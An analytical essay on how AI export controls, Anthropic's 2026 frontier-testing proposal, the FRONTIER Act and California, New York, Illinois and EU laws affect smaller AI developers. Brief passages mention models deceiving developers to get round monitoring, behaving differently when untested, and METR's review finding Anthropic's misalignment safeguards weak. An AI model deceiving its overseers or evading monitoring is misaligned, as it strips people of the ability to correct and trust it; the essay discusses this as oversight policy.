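Nvidia, which loses sales when a cap takes effect, publicly called the rule misguided the day it was announced and said it would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU members and not others. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American partners and allies in the months before the rule was rescinded.

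None of these objectors was a small company, and the government did not publish an estimate of how the rule would affect small companies. Export rules are exempt from the law that usually requires such an analysis, and BIS did not prepare one.

### Why the government wanted approved operators

BIS worried that chips sold to other countries would end up in China. It cited reports of Chinese companies buying them through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls, and argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it see who was buying and where the chips went. It also wanted the largest clusters to be in countries with a low risk of theft or misuse. It said that releasing the technology in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

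The caps were partly meant to get companies to accept inspection. BIS wrote that the caps would encourage data-centre owners to meet the conditions for approved status. On this view, the preference given to approved companies was a reward for good security, and few would have volunteered for annual assessments and chip counts without that reward.

BIS also gave a reason that has less to do with safety, which was that national security required the United States to keep its technological lead, and that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to do so. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) describes how far the policy had moved from controls aimed simply at China, since the government now decided how many chips a country could import, where companies could install them and how they had to protect them.

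### What replaced it

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Meanwhile, the rule's text remained in the federal regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them, still showed the conditions for approved operators in August 2026.

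The November 2026 rule on rented chips formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It removed the country caps, the small-order exemption and the approved-operator scheme for data centres, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that recommends Nvidia's shares. This loosened controls on most of the capped countries. For example, a Polish company of any size can now buy advanced chips without an American licence or a limit.

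The new rule still favours American owners, though in a simpler way, in Malaysia and the other four countries where it requires licences. Google is exempt and no longer has a 7% limit, while the Malaysian start-up has lost its exemption and needs a licence even for its first advanced chip. On paper, the rule treats the two less equally than the one the government called unfair to second-tier countries, but the practical effect depends heavily on how readily BIS grants licences. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the new rule to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asian data centres, according to the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

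In the Gulf, the Trump administration has relied on negotiation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the rescission allowed work with countries that the old rule would have limited. The same week, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the US commerce secretary said American companies would operate its data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Either allowance would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country.

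These deals still favour large operators that Washington trusts, but a company now has to win that trust case by case. The Diffusion Rule at least published detailed conditions for national status, including requirements for windows. A smaller company in Abu Dhabi can apply for an ordinary licence, but there is no published standard it could meet to get standing approval, and it is unlikely to have a government negotiating for it.

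### Whether large operators were safer

There is a good security argument for concentrating chips at a few sites. Inspectors would have two places to visit if 100,000 H100s were in two data centres, but at least 59 if the chips were split among 59 buyers with about 1,700 each. Most of those buyers also could not afford the guards and annual assessments that the rule required.

The small-order exemption was generous to small buyers, which left it open to abuse. It allowed each buyer more than twice the compute that the November 2026 rule treats as "significant" when a data centre provides it to Chinese companies. Thirty front companies, each falsely certifying that it was independent, could have acquired about 50,000 H100s a year without a licence. BIS would have received their names but would have had to find out who controlled them.

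Large purchases don't guarantee security. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and some of those chips may have gone to China. The Diffusion Rule's useful security measures were vetting owners and counting chips, and BIS could have applied them to a company of any size that was willing to pay for them.

The argument for a few sites also does not explain why universal and national operators had different limits. Both had to meet much the same physical standards, and neither could train a controlled model in Malaysia without permission. If a Malaysian company and Google each had 100,000 chips in Johor, the two sites would be equally attractive to a thief, and the Malaysian government could seize either. The United States has more power to punish Google, which is a reason to check the Malaysian company more carefully but a weak reason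 to let Google's limit grow with its worldwide fleet. The percentage limits make more sense as a way to keep most compute in the United States and allied countries, which was also one of BIS's aims.

Oracle proposed instead to control dangerous uses, such as weapons development and the training of frontier models, along with certain users of very large numbers of chips. This would have treated small companies better. But BIS can count chips more easily than it can find out what they are used for, and it would have depended heavily on cloud companies such as Oracle for that information.

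BIS could have kept its security conditions and applied them more openly. It could have set the same limit per site for every approved owner from outside the embargoed countries and given all applicants the 30-day target. It could also have let small companies put their chips in a building that already had approval and share the cost of guards and assessments. The actual rule required both the owner and the operator of the chips to have approved status if they were different companies.

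Such a scheme would still have needed more staff at BIS, because one physical inspection can cover a building shared by twenty owners, but investigators must check separately who controls each owner. It would also have needed the host country's co-operation, which may now be easier to get. Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to inews24. If Malaysian inspectors supervised the centres well and shared the results, Washington would have less reason to exempt American owners while requiring a licence from local ones.

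## Anthropic's 2026 proposal for compulsory testing of frontier models

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US Congress. It proposes that the largest AI developers test their models for catastrophic risks, have outsiders check the results, and answer to a government agency that could act on those results. Anthropic would have to obey such a law, whereas the export controls it supports restrict its Chinese rivals and the companies that sell them chips. The law would help Anthropic against its competitors only if it burdened them more than it burdened Anthropic.

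### Which developers would have to test

The duties would apply to developers that make models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute condition of 10^25 FLOP excludes few serious developers. GPT-6 Astra took about 94 times that much. A thousand Nvidia B300s, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about four months, and renting them at the late-November price would cost about $20 million. The money condition therefore accounts for nearly all the exemptions of small companies.

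In the essay he published with the framework, Amodei mentions only "a threshold of compute" and gives no figure. If Congress set that threshold at 10^25 FLOP and left out the money condition, the law could cover a start-up with $50 million to spend on chips. Amodei was probably simplifying, since the essay refers readers to the full proposal, but the two versions would affect challengers very differently.

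### What the evaluator would do

Covered developers would test for the four dangers Amodei names: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would publish a safety framework explaining how they make decisions, and a risk report at least every six months. When they released a significantly more capable model, they would also publish a system card summarising the model's tests, abilities and limitations. They would have 15 days to tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

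Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to begin regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets, but the developer could not otherwise stop it from publishing criticism.

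These provisions don't make a developer wait for the evaluator before each release. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which could be several months old, and the developer writes the system card itself. Amodei's essay suggests something stricter. He compares AI models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. How long the law would delay releases depends on which version Congress followed.

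### How the government could block a model

Anthropic proposes several enforcement options. Under the main one, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, forbid the developer to release more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

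Anthropic also lists ways to stop the agency from abusing this power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for any remedy and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a fast appeal. These safeguards matter for competition as well as civil liberty, because an official who could block models at will could block those of a favored company's rivals.

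In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft adopted the most restrictive of the options for government power, under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

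The draft was also weaker than the framework on evaluators. The framework recommends standards for them and suggests licences and ratings. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised, after several days of criticism, to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

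A court hearing would protect a challenger from a hostile official, but an incumbent could afford it more easily. Google could keep selling its other models during a long case, while a start-up with a single model would have nothing to sell.

### The November principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. The testing principle is tougher than the October draft. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, government agencies or government-licensed organisations would do the testing. As long as it followed "a well-defined administrative process", the government could stop a company from training a model,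 using it internally or releasing it.

As Stanton describes them, the five principles apply to frontier models and "all frontier AI companies", with no exemption for low revenue or spending. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. That reasoning applies to a small frontier developer as much as to a large one. According to Lawfare, he has also repeatedly said that regulation should spare small companies not working at the frontier. The two positions are compatible, but they leave out the case that matters most for competition, a small company that has reached the frontier or is about to.

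### Rival designs

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026. Its main proposal is a compulsory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore have little force until CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The deadline is a weakness for safety, but it would protect challengers by limiting how long they could wait for a test.

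President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models in the same month. It left testing voluntary, and Amodei wanted it to require tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A voluntary scheme creates no legal barrier to entry, but a company that expects to fail can decline the test.

Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire private verifiers, licensed by CAISI, to audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audits would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

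In July, the two sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers into three tiers. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The table compares the tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Anthropic's framework.

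| Developer | Training compute | Money condition | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research, per year | Regular review by an independent evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Yearly compliance audit |
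| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Anthropic's financial condition requires a company to meet only one of its thresholds, while the FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet all of its own. For example, a start-up might raise $12 billion from investors and spend it all on developing a model within three years, without yet selling anything. Anthropic's framework would cover it in any year when it spent more than $1 billion on research. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lowest tier and need no outside check, even though it could have one of the most capable models in the world. The FRONTIER Act therefore places a lighter burden on well-funded challengers, but it also leaves a more dangerous gap in oversight.

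### What testing can and cannot show

Tests are better at finding dangerous abilities than at ruling them out. An evaluator can show that a model is able to break into a well-defended network by getting it to do so, but if the model fails, someone with better tools or more patience might still get it to succeed. Loss of control is harder to test for than hacking, because it depends on how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

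METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already done the kind of review that Anthropic's framework would require. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

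The review is good evidence for giving outsiders access to confidential material. Examples that Anthropic left out of the published report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review gives less reason for confidence in using tests to decide which models are safe to release. METR's agreement rested mostly on the limits of the models' abilities, and the next generation will have fewer limits. Its findings also probably wouldn't have triggered any penalty under the framework's main enforcement option, because METR did not find a significant risk of catastrophe and an evaluator's low confidence in a report is not a listed violation. The agency could require developers to show strong evidence of safety, but on METR's account Anthropic itself might have failed that requirement in July.

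### Too few evaluators

Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Independent evaluators need to understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that make them, and such people are scarce. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as employees, which is a lot of this expertise for one developer to use.

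Suppose that qualified evaluators can complete ten full reviews a year, and that five large developers each need two. A sixth company that grows past the threshold must then wait for someone to hire and train more evaluators, or outbid an incumbent for existing ones. Under Anthropic's main enforcement option, a missing evaluation is a violation, and the agency could forbid the company to release further covered models until it had one. A shortage of evaluators could therefore act as a ban on newcomers, even though Congress never intended one.

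Licensing could make the shortage worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could license only verifiers it found to be independent of the AI industry, where many of the people with the right skills have worked. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would encourage careful work, but also give verifiers a reason to prefer established developers with long records over new ones with unfamiliar methods.

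Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, sees the opposite danger in Anthropic's October draft. Hashim quotes him as saying that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Challengers could then easily find an evaluator, but the evaluation might be worth very little.

The FRONTIER Act avoids much of the harm to challengers by requiring a licensed verifier only for very large developers. A challenger would not need one until it had earned more than $5 billion in three years. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for verifiers and on their independence.

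The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff could do the assessments, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would not have to compete for clients, so incumbents could not outbid newcomers for their services. But newcomers would still need the government to hire enough evaluators.

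### What six weeks of delay costs

If a new model is competitive for 26 weeks and testing takes the first six, the developer loses about 23% of the time it has to sell the model before better ones replace it.

The developer loses that much only if its rivals do not wait. If every company's releases move back six weeks, the models that will replace this one also arrive six weeks late. The developer still gets 26 competitive weeks, but they start later, and it must pay staff and rent in the meantime.

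If an incumbent's model and a challenger's would each be competitive for 26 weeks, unequal waits can put the challenger well behind. An incumbent whose evaluators have followed its model throughout development might need only one more week at the end, which would take up 4% of that time and leave 25 weeks of sales. A challenger that waits six weeks for an evaluator and then spends six weeks in testing loses 12 weeks, or 46%, and has 14 weeks of sales.

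Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators could widen or narrow this difference. Evaluators who work inside a company can do much of the testing before a model is finished, which shortens the final wait. A challenger benefits only if it can get embedded evaluators too, and Anthropic already has them.

The speed limit would probably slow the leaders more than their followers. In one version Amodei suggests, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, waiting 14 days after each model finishes training, or about 8% of a 26-week period. A follower whose new model only matched those already on sale might not have to wait, which would let it catch up slightly.

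### Standards and security duties

Testing rules are often based on what leading companies already do, partly because nobody else has much experience. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". Anthropic proposes compulsory risk reports and system cards, and it already publishes both, so it would need to change less than a newcomer that had never written either.

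Paperwork alone is unlikely to keep out a company as large as those Anthropic wants to cover. Standards could do more harm if they required a particular method. For example, a rule that every developer must monitor conversations as the leading companies do could exclude a company whose safer model needed less monitoring. Such a rule would also be hard to apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

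Anthropic also wants covered developers to protect their models' weights, training systems and technical secrets against outside attackers and their own staff, with regular simulated attacks to test the defences. This puts small companies at a disadvantage, because foreign spies who want a frontier model will try just as hard to steal it from a small developer as from a large one. A small company can rent well-protected data centres, but it still has to vet its staff and secure its own software. The duty still has a strong safety case, because a stolen model is as dangerous as any other with the same abilities, and the thief can remove its safeguards.

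One part of the security proposal could favour incumbents for no good reason. Anthropic wants covered developers to have channels for warning the government and one another about attempts to copy their models. An exempt challenger would not automatically get those warnings, although it might need them more than Google does.

### The gap left by exemptions

Supporters of these proposals argue that the thresholds prevent entrenchment. If only the largest companies have to pay for evaluators, guard against spies and wait for results, the law burdens incumbents and gives their smaller rivals a small advantage. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says its requirements fall "only on the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is a good answer for a company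 that stays below the thresholds, but a successful challenger will cross them and may then need an evaluator just when it is starting to threaten the incumbents.

The exemption also creates a safety risk, because an exempt company can build a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework would not cover a developer that earns $400 million a year from AI and spends $900 million on AI research. If that developer spent half its research budget renting B300s for a single training run, at the same price and speed as before, it could train a model with about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is almost a quarter of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra and more than 20 times Anthropic's compute threshold. Each year, better training methods would allow the same budget to produce a more capable model.

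Under Anthropic's main enforcement option, the agency would have little power over this company, because the listed violations all concern duties that apply only to covered developers. The FRONTIER Act would do better, because the company would count as "large" and need a yearly audit. The commerce secretary could also suspend any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the size of its developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and that the secretary could renew an order only after making a new finding.

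The proposal separates the power to stop a model from the duty to pay for regular testing, so a small challenger could avoid most of the cost, but its dangerous models could still be stopped. The secretary would have to know about the danger first. Even developers in the lowest tier would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about serious incidents, but they would write the reports themselves, and the secretary might learn of a danger from an incident too late to prevent harm.

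Existing liability law would give an exempt company another reason to be careful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to keep this law and argues that complying with a testing law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. But a company with $400 million in revenue could not pay for several billion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full harm it could do.

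The thresholds will also need to change as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt more companies but could not extend the rules to small models if those became dangerous. Anthropic recommends a yearly review and suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense. Abilities are a much better measure of danger than revenue is. But finding out what a model can do requires testing it, so even companies that turned out to be exempt would need at least a short screening test.

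## Laws that exempt smaller developers: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

Four laws impose safety duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models but exempt at least some smaller companies. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. None of the four requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model, though Anthropic's 2026 proposal might. The laws differ in whom they exempt, so the same challenger can have almost no duties in California and be fully covered in Europe.

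### California's vetoed bill

The argument over size thresholds goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have covered models that took 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers would have had to build in a way to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. The fine for a first offence could have been up to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, so the maximum would have been higher for models whose compute cost more.

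One reason Governor Gavin Newsom gave for vetoing the bill was that it covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection would cover more start-ups.

Newsom then appointed a working group, which advised against thresholds based on developer size. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. It also warned that such thresholds could cover large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

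The legislature used a size threshold anyway. SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, initially set the threshold at $100 million in annual revenue and required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers raised it to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

Some of those opponents wanted no revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Anthropic supported the bill and praised its exemption for smaller companies. Incumbents were therefore on both sides, and the trade groups' version would have put more of the burden on challengers. The trade groups may have believed the safety argument or simply found it a convenient way to attack the bill.

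### What the four laws require

The California terms in the table come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, and the New York terms come from the amended act published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois terms follow summaries by the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU terms come mainly from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models*.

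| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission |
| Annual revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No condition |
| Main duties | Published safety framework, risk summary for each model, incident reports within 15 days | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Published safety framework, report for each model, incident reports | Notice to the Commission, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
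| Compulsory test or audit | None | None | Yearly outside audit, not tied to releases | Developer's own testing |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate amount for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

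The three state laws have two tiers. In California and New York, a developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each model, listing details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But under both acts, the state's attorney general can fine only large developers for breaking these rules.

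The trade groups had complained that SB 53 covered powerful models only if their developers had $500 million in revenue. The complaint was technically wrong, because the law's lower tier covers developers with less revenue, but it is close to right in practice. The legislature seems to have known that it was taking a risk, because it wrote into the act that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need another law.

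The revenue figure includes the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. A start-up would therefore lose the exemption if Amazon controlled it, but not if Amazon held a minority stake without control. The revenue also doesn't have to come from AI. A carmaker that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would be a "large frontier developer" because of its car sales.

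New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the act's fines to a tenth of the original amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The new threshold helped well-funded challengers. A start-up that had spent $300 million on compute and had no revenue would have had the full duties under the old test, but now has only the light ones.

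MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers SB 53 is aimed at. A fuller list should come from New York, which must publish the names of the large developers that register. Foreign companies are not exempt, because the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Alibaba, for example, easily passes the revenue threshold, so whether it counts as a large developer depends on how much compute it uses for a single model.

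### The compute thresholds in dollars

A compute threshold matters to a start-up only if the start-up can afford to reach it. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, and rents for $2.50 an hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs $17 million. The table repeats the calculation for the newer B300, using the late-November 2026 rental price.

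| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations a second | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Price per hour | $2.50 | $7.19 |
| Cost of 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | $20 million |
| Cost of 10^26 FLOP | $174 million | $200 million |

The newer chip does the work in 40% of the time, but at these prices the run is no cheaper. These figures also leave out staff, data, experiments and failed runs, so a company needs well over $200 million to produce a model above the state threshold. Very few start-ups have that much, so the compute threshold already exempts nearly all small companies. The revenue threshold matters mainly for the rare start-up that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars before selling much.

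SB 1047's condition of $100 million in training costs would have excluded almost nobody at current prices, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about twice that. If prices had fallen by half, the condition would have begun to exempt models, and it would have exempted more as training got even cheaper, including models more capable than those the bill was written for.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a start-up with $50 million could cross it, and low revenue would not exempt it. The start-up might therefore be tempted to stay just below the threshold. Training a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $18 million in chip rental. Going up to 1.1 × 10^25 adds $4 million in rental and brings all the duties in the last column of the earlier table. If those duties cost $5 million a year, the extra training costs more than twice as much as it would without the law.

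Two parts of the EU rules make this less attractive. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category. This may let a small developer with a harmless model avoid the classification, although the argument takes time and legal fees.

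All four laws have to deal with models that developers build in stages. California and New York add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for later training would cross the threshold. In the EU, a distilled or compressed version of a model inherits the original's compute for at least the lower tier of duties, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). These duties are mostly documentation and start at 10^23 FLOP. A company could spend $100,000 distilling a large model and still have to meet them.

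SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant for those who cannot afford compute, with a report due by January 2027. The plan depends on state budget funding, and the Assembly committee describes the cluster as mainly for academic researchers. Unless California spends on the scale of a frontier developer, CalCompute will do more to help people study large models than to help them build competing ones.

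### What compliance costs

If the full duties cost every covered company $5 million a year, roughly the cost of 12 specialists at $400,000 each, they would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, 1% from one with $500 million and 25% from one with $20 million. This disproportionate burden is the usual argument for exempting small companies, and the American laws largely reflect it. The company with $20 million would not have to pay the $5 million in any of the three states, but it could have to in the EU if it trained a large enough model.

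The actual cost of complying is harder to estimate. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated staff time and other expenses for each duty. For a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, it put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and verification at another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total. The assessment did not cover general-purpose models, because EU lawmakers added those rules later. Nor can the percentage simply be applied to them, because a safety framework does not become ten times as expensive to write when the model takes ten times as much compute.

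The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 gives no figure for developers' costs, but it does contain some indirect evidence. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise "practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic had a reason to make compliance look easy, but it was already publishing similar documents, so its extra cost was probably small.

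A newcomer would have more to do, but SB 53 also helps it by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, so it can read several before writing its own. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks published reporting would be the quickest requirement to introduce because these templates exist. But copying a framework is easier than following it, and SB 53 fines a large developer that fails to follow its own, so a company that copies Google's commitments needs enough staff to meet them.

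Of the four, only New York makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them, in "pro rata shares", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If five companies split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. New York could still remove this difference by basing the shares on revenue when it writes the detailed rules.

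### Whether the duties reach exempt companies

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that start-ups say revenue exemptions do not free them from the extra burden. He concludes that lawmakers should look at what AI companies experience as well as what a bill exempts. Airia, which sells compliance software, predicts that the Illinois duties "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement".

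This could happen in several ways. A hospital that buys an AI product might ask every supplier for the documents that Illinois requires from OpenAI. An investor might want a start-up to prepare for the full duties years before they apply. A large developer might change the terms on which start-ups use its models to keep the promises in its own framework.

How hard this would be for a start-up depends a lot on which model it uses. A start-up that builds a medical product on Claude can give the hospital Anthropic's published risk report and write only about its own changes. If it has adapted an open-weight model instead, it may find no such report and would have to do the testing itself or lose the sale. This could push small companies towards models from large developers that document their models well, which would strengthen incumbents even though no law required it.

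The texts of the laws give the objection less support. SB 53 places duties on frontier model developers but does not require them to impose any on their customers. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check whether their customers intended to train a covered model, so a start-up renting chips would have been checked by its supplier. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* notes that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model, including start-ups, to information about it from the provider.

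So far this is mostly a dispute between predictions. Frazier wrote in January 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than a month and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and he gives no figures. Airia wrote before the governor of Illinois had signed the bill, and it sells software that produces the paperwork it says companies will need. Both may be right, since large companies often send suppliers long questionnaires. But many customers would ask about the safety of an AI product even without these laws, so the laws are responsible only for the additional questions.

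California's first official reports, due from January 2027, will not settle the matter because the law requires them to cover safety incidents and whistleblowers' complaints, not contracts. Comparing the questionnaires that exempt start-ups received before and after 2026 would be more useful. If the new questions closely followed the wording of SB 53, the start-ups would have a good case.

### Crossing the threshold

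An exemption can also make a company's duties jump suddenly when it grows past a certain size. The Institute for Security and Technology made this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It called the audits and tests "a tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and said that the effect would depend on where the threshold was and who paid. The state laws now set the threshold and partly settle who pays.

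Once a frontier developer's revenue passes $500 million, it has to write and publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and normally report every three months on the risks of models it uses internally. It also has to give employees a way to raise warnings anonymously. In New York it has to register and, if it is a private company, name everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the past five years. In Illinois it will need a yearly audit from 2028.

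If all this costs $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million more in revenue to be as well off as before. A company that doubles its revenue every year adds that much in about four weeks, while one growing at 10% a year takes about six months. The cost is therefore minor for a challenger with a real chance of catching OpenAI, but it could influence a slower-growing company that trains large models and has settled into a small market.

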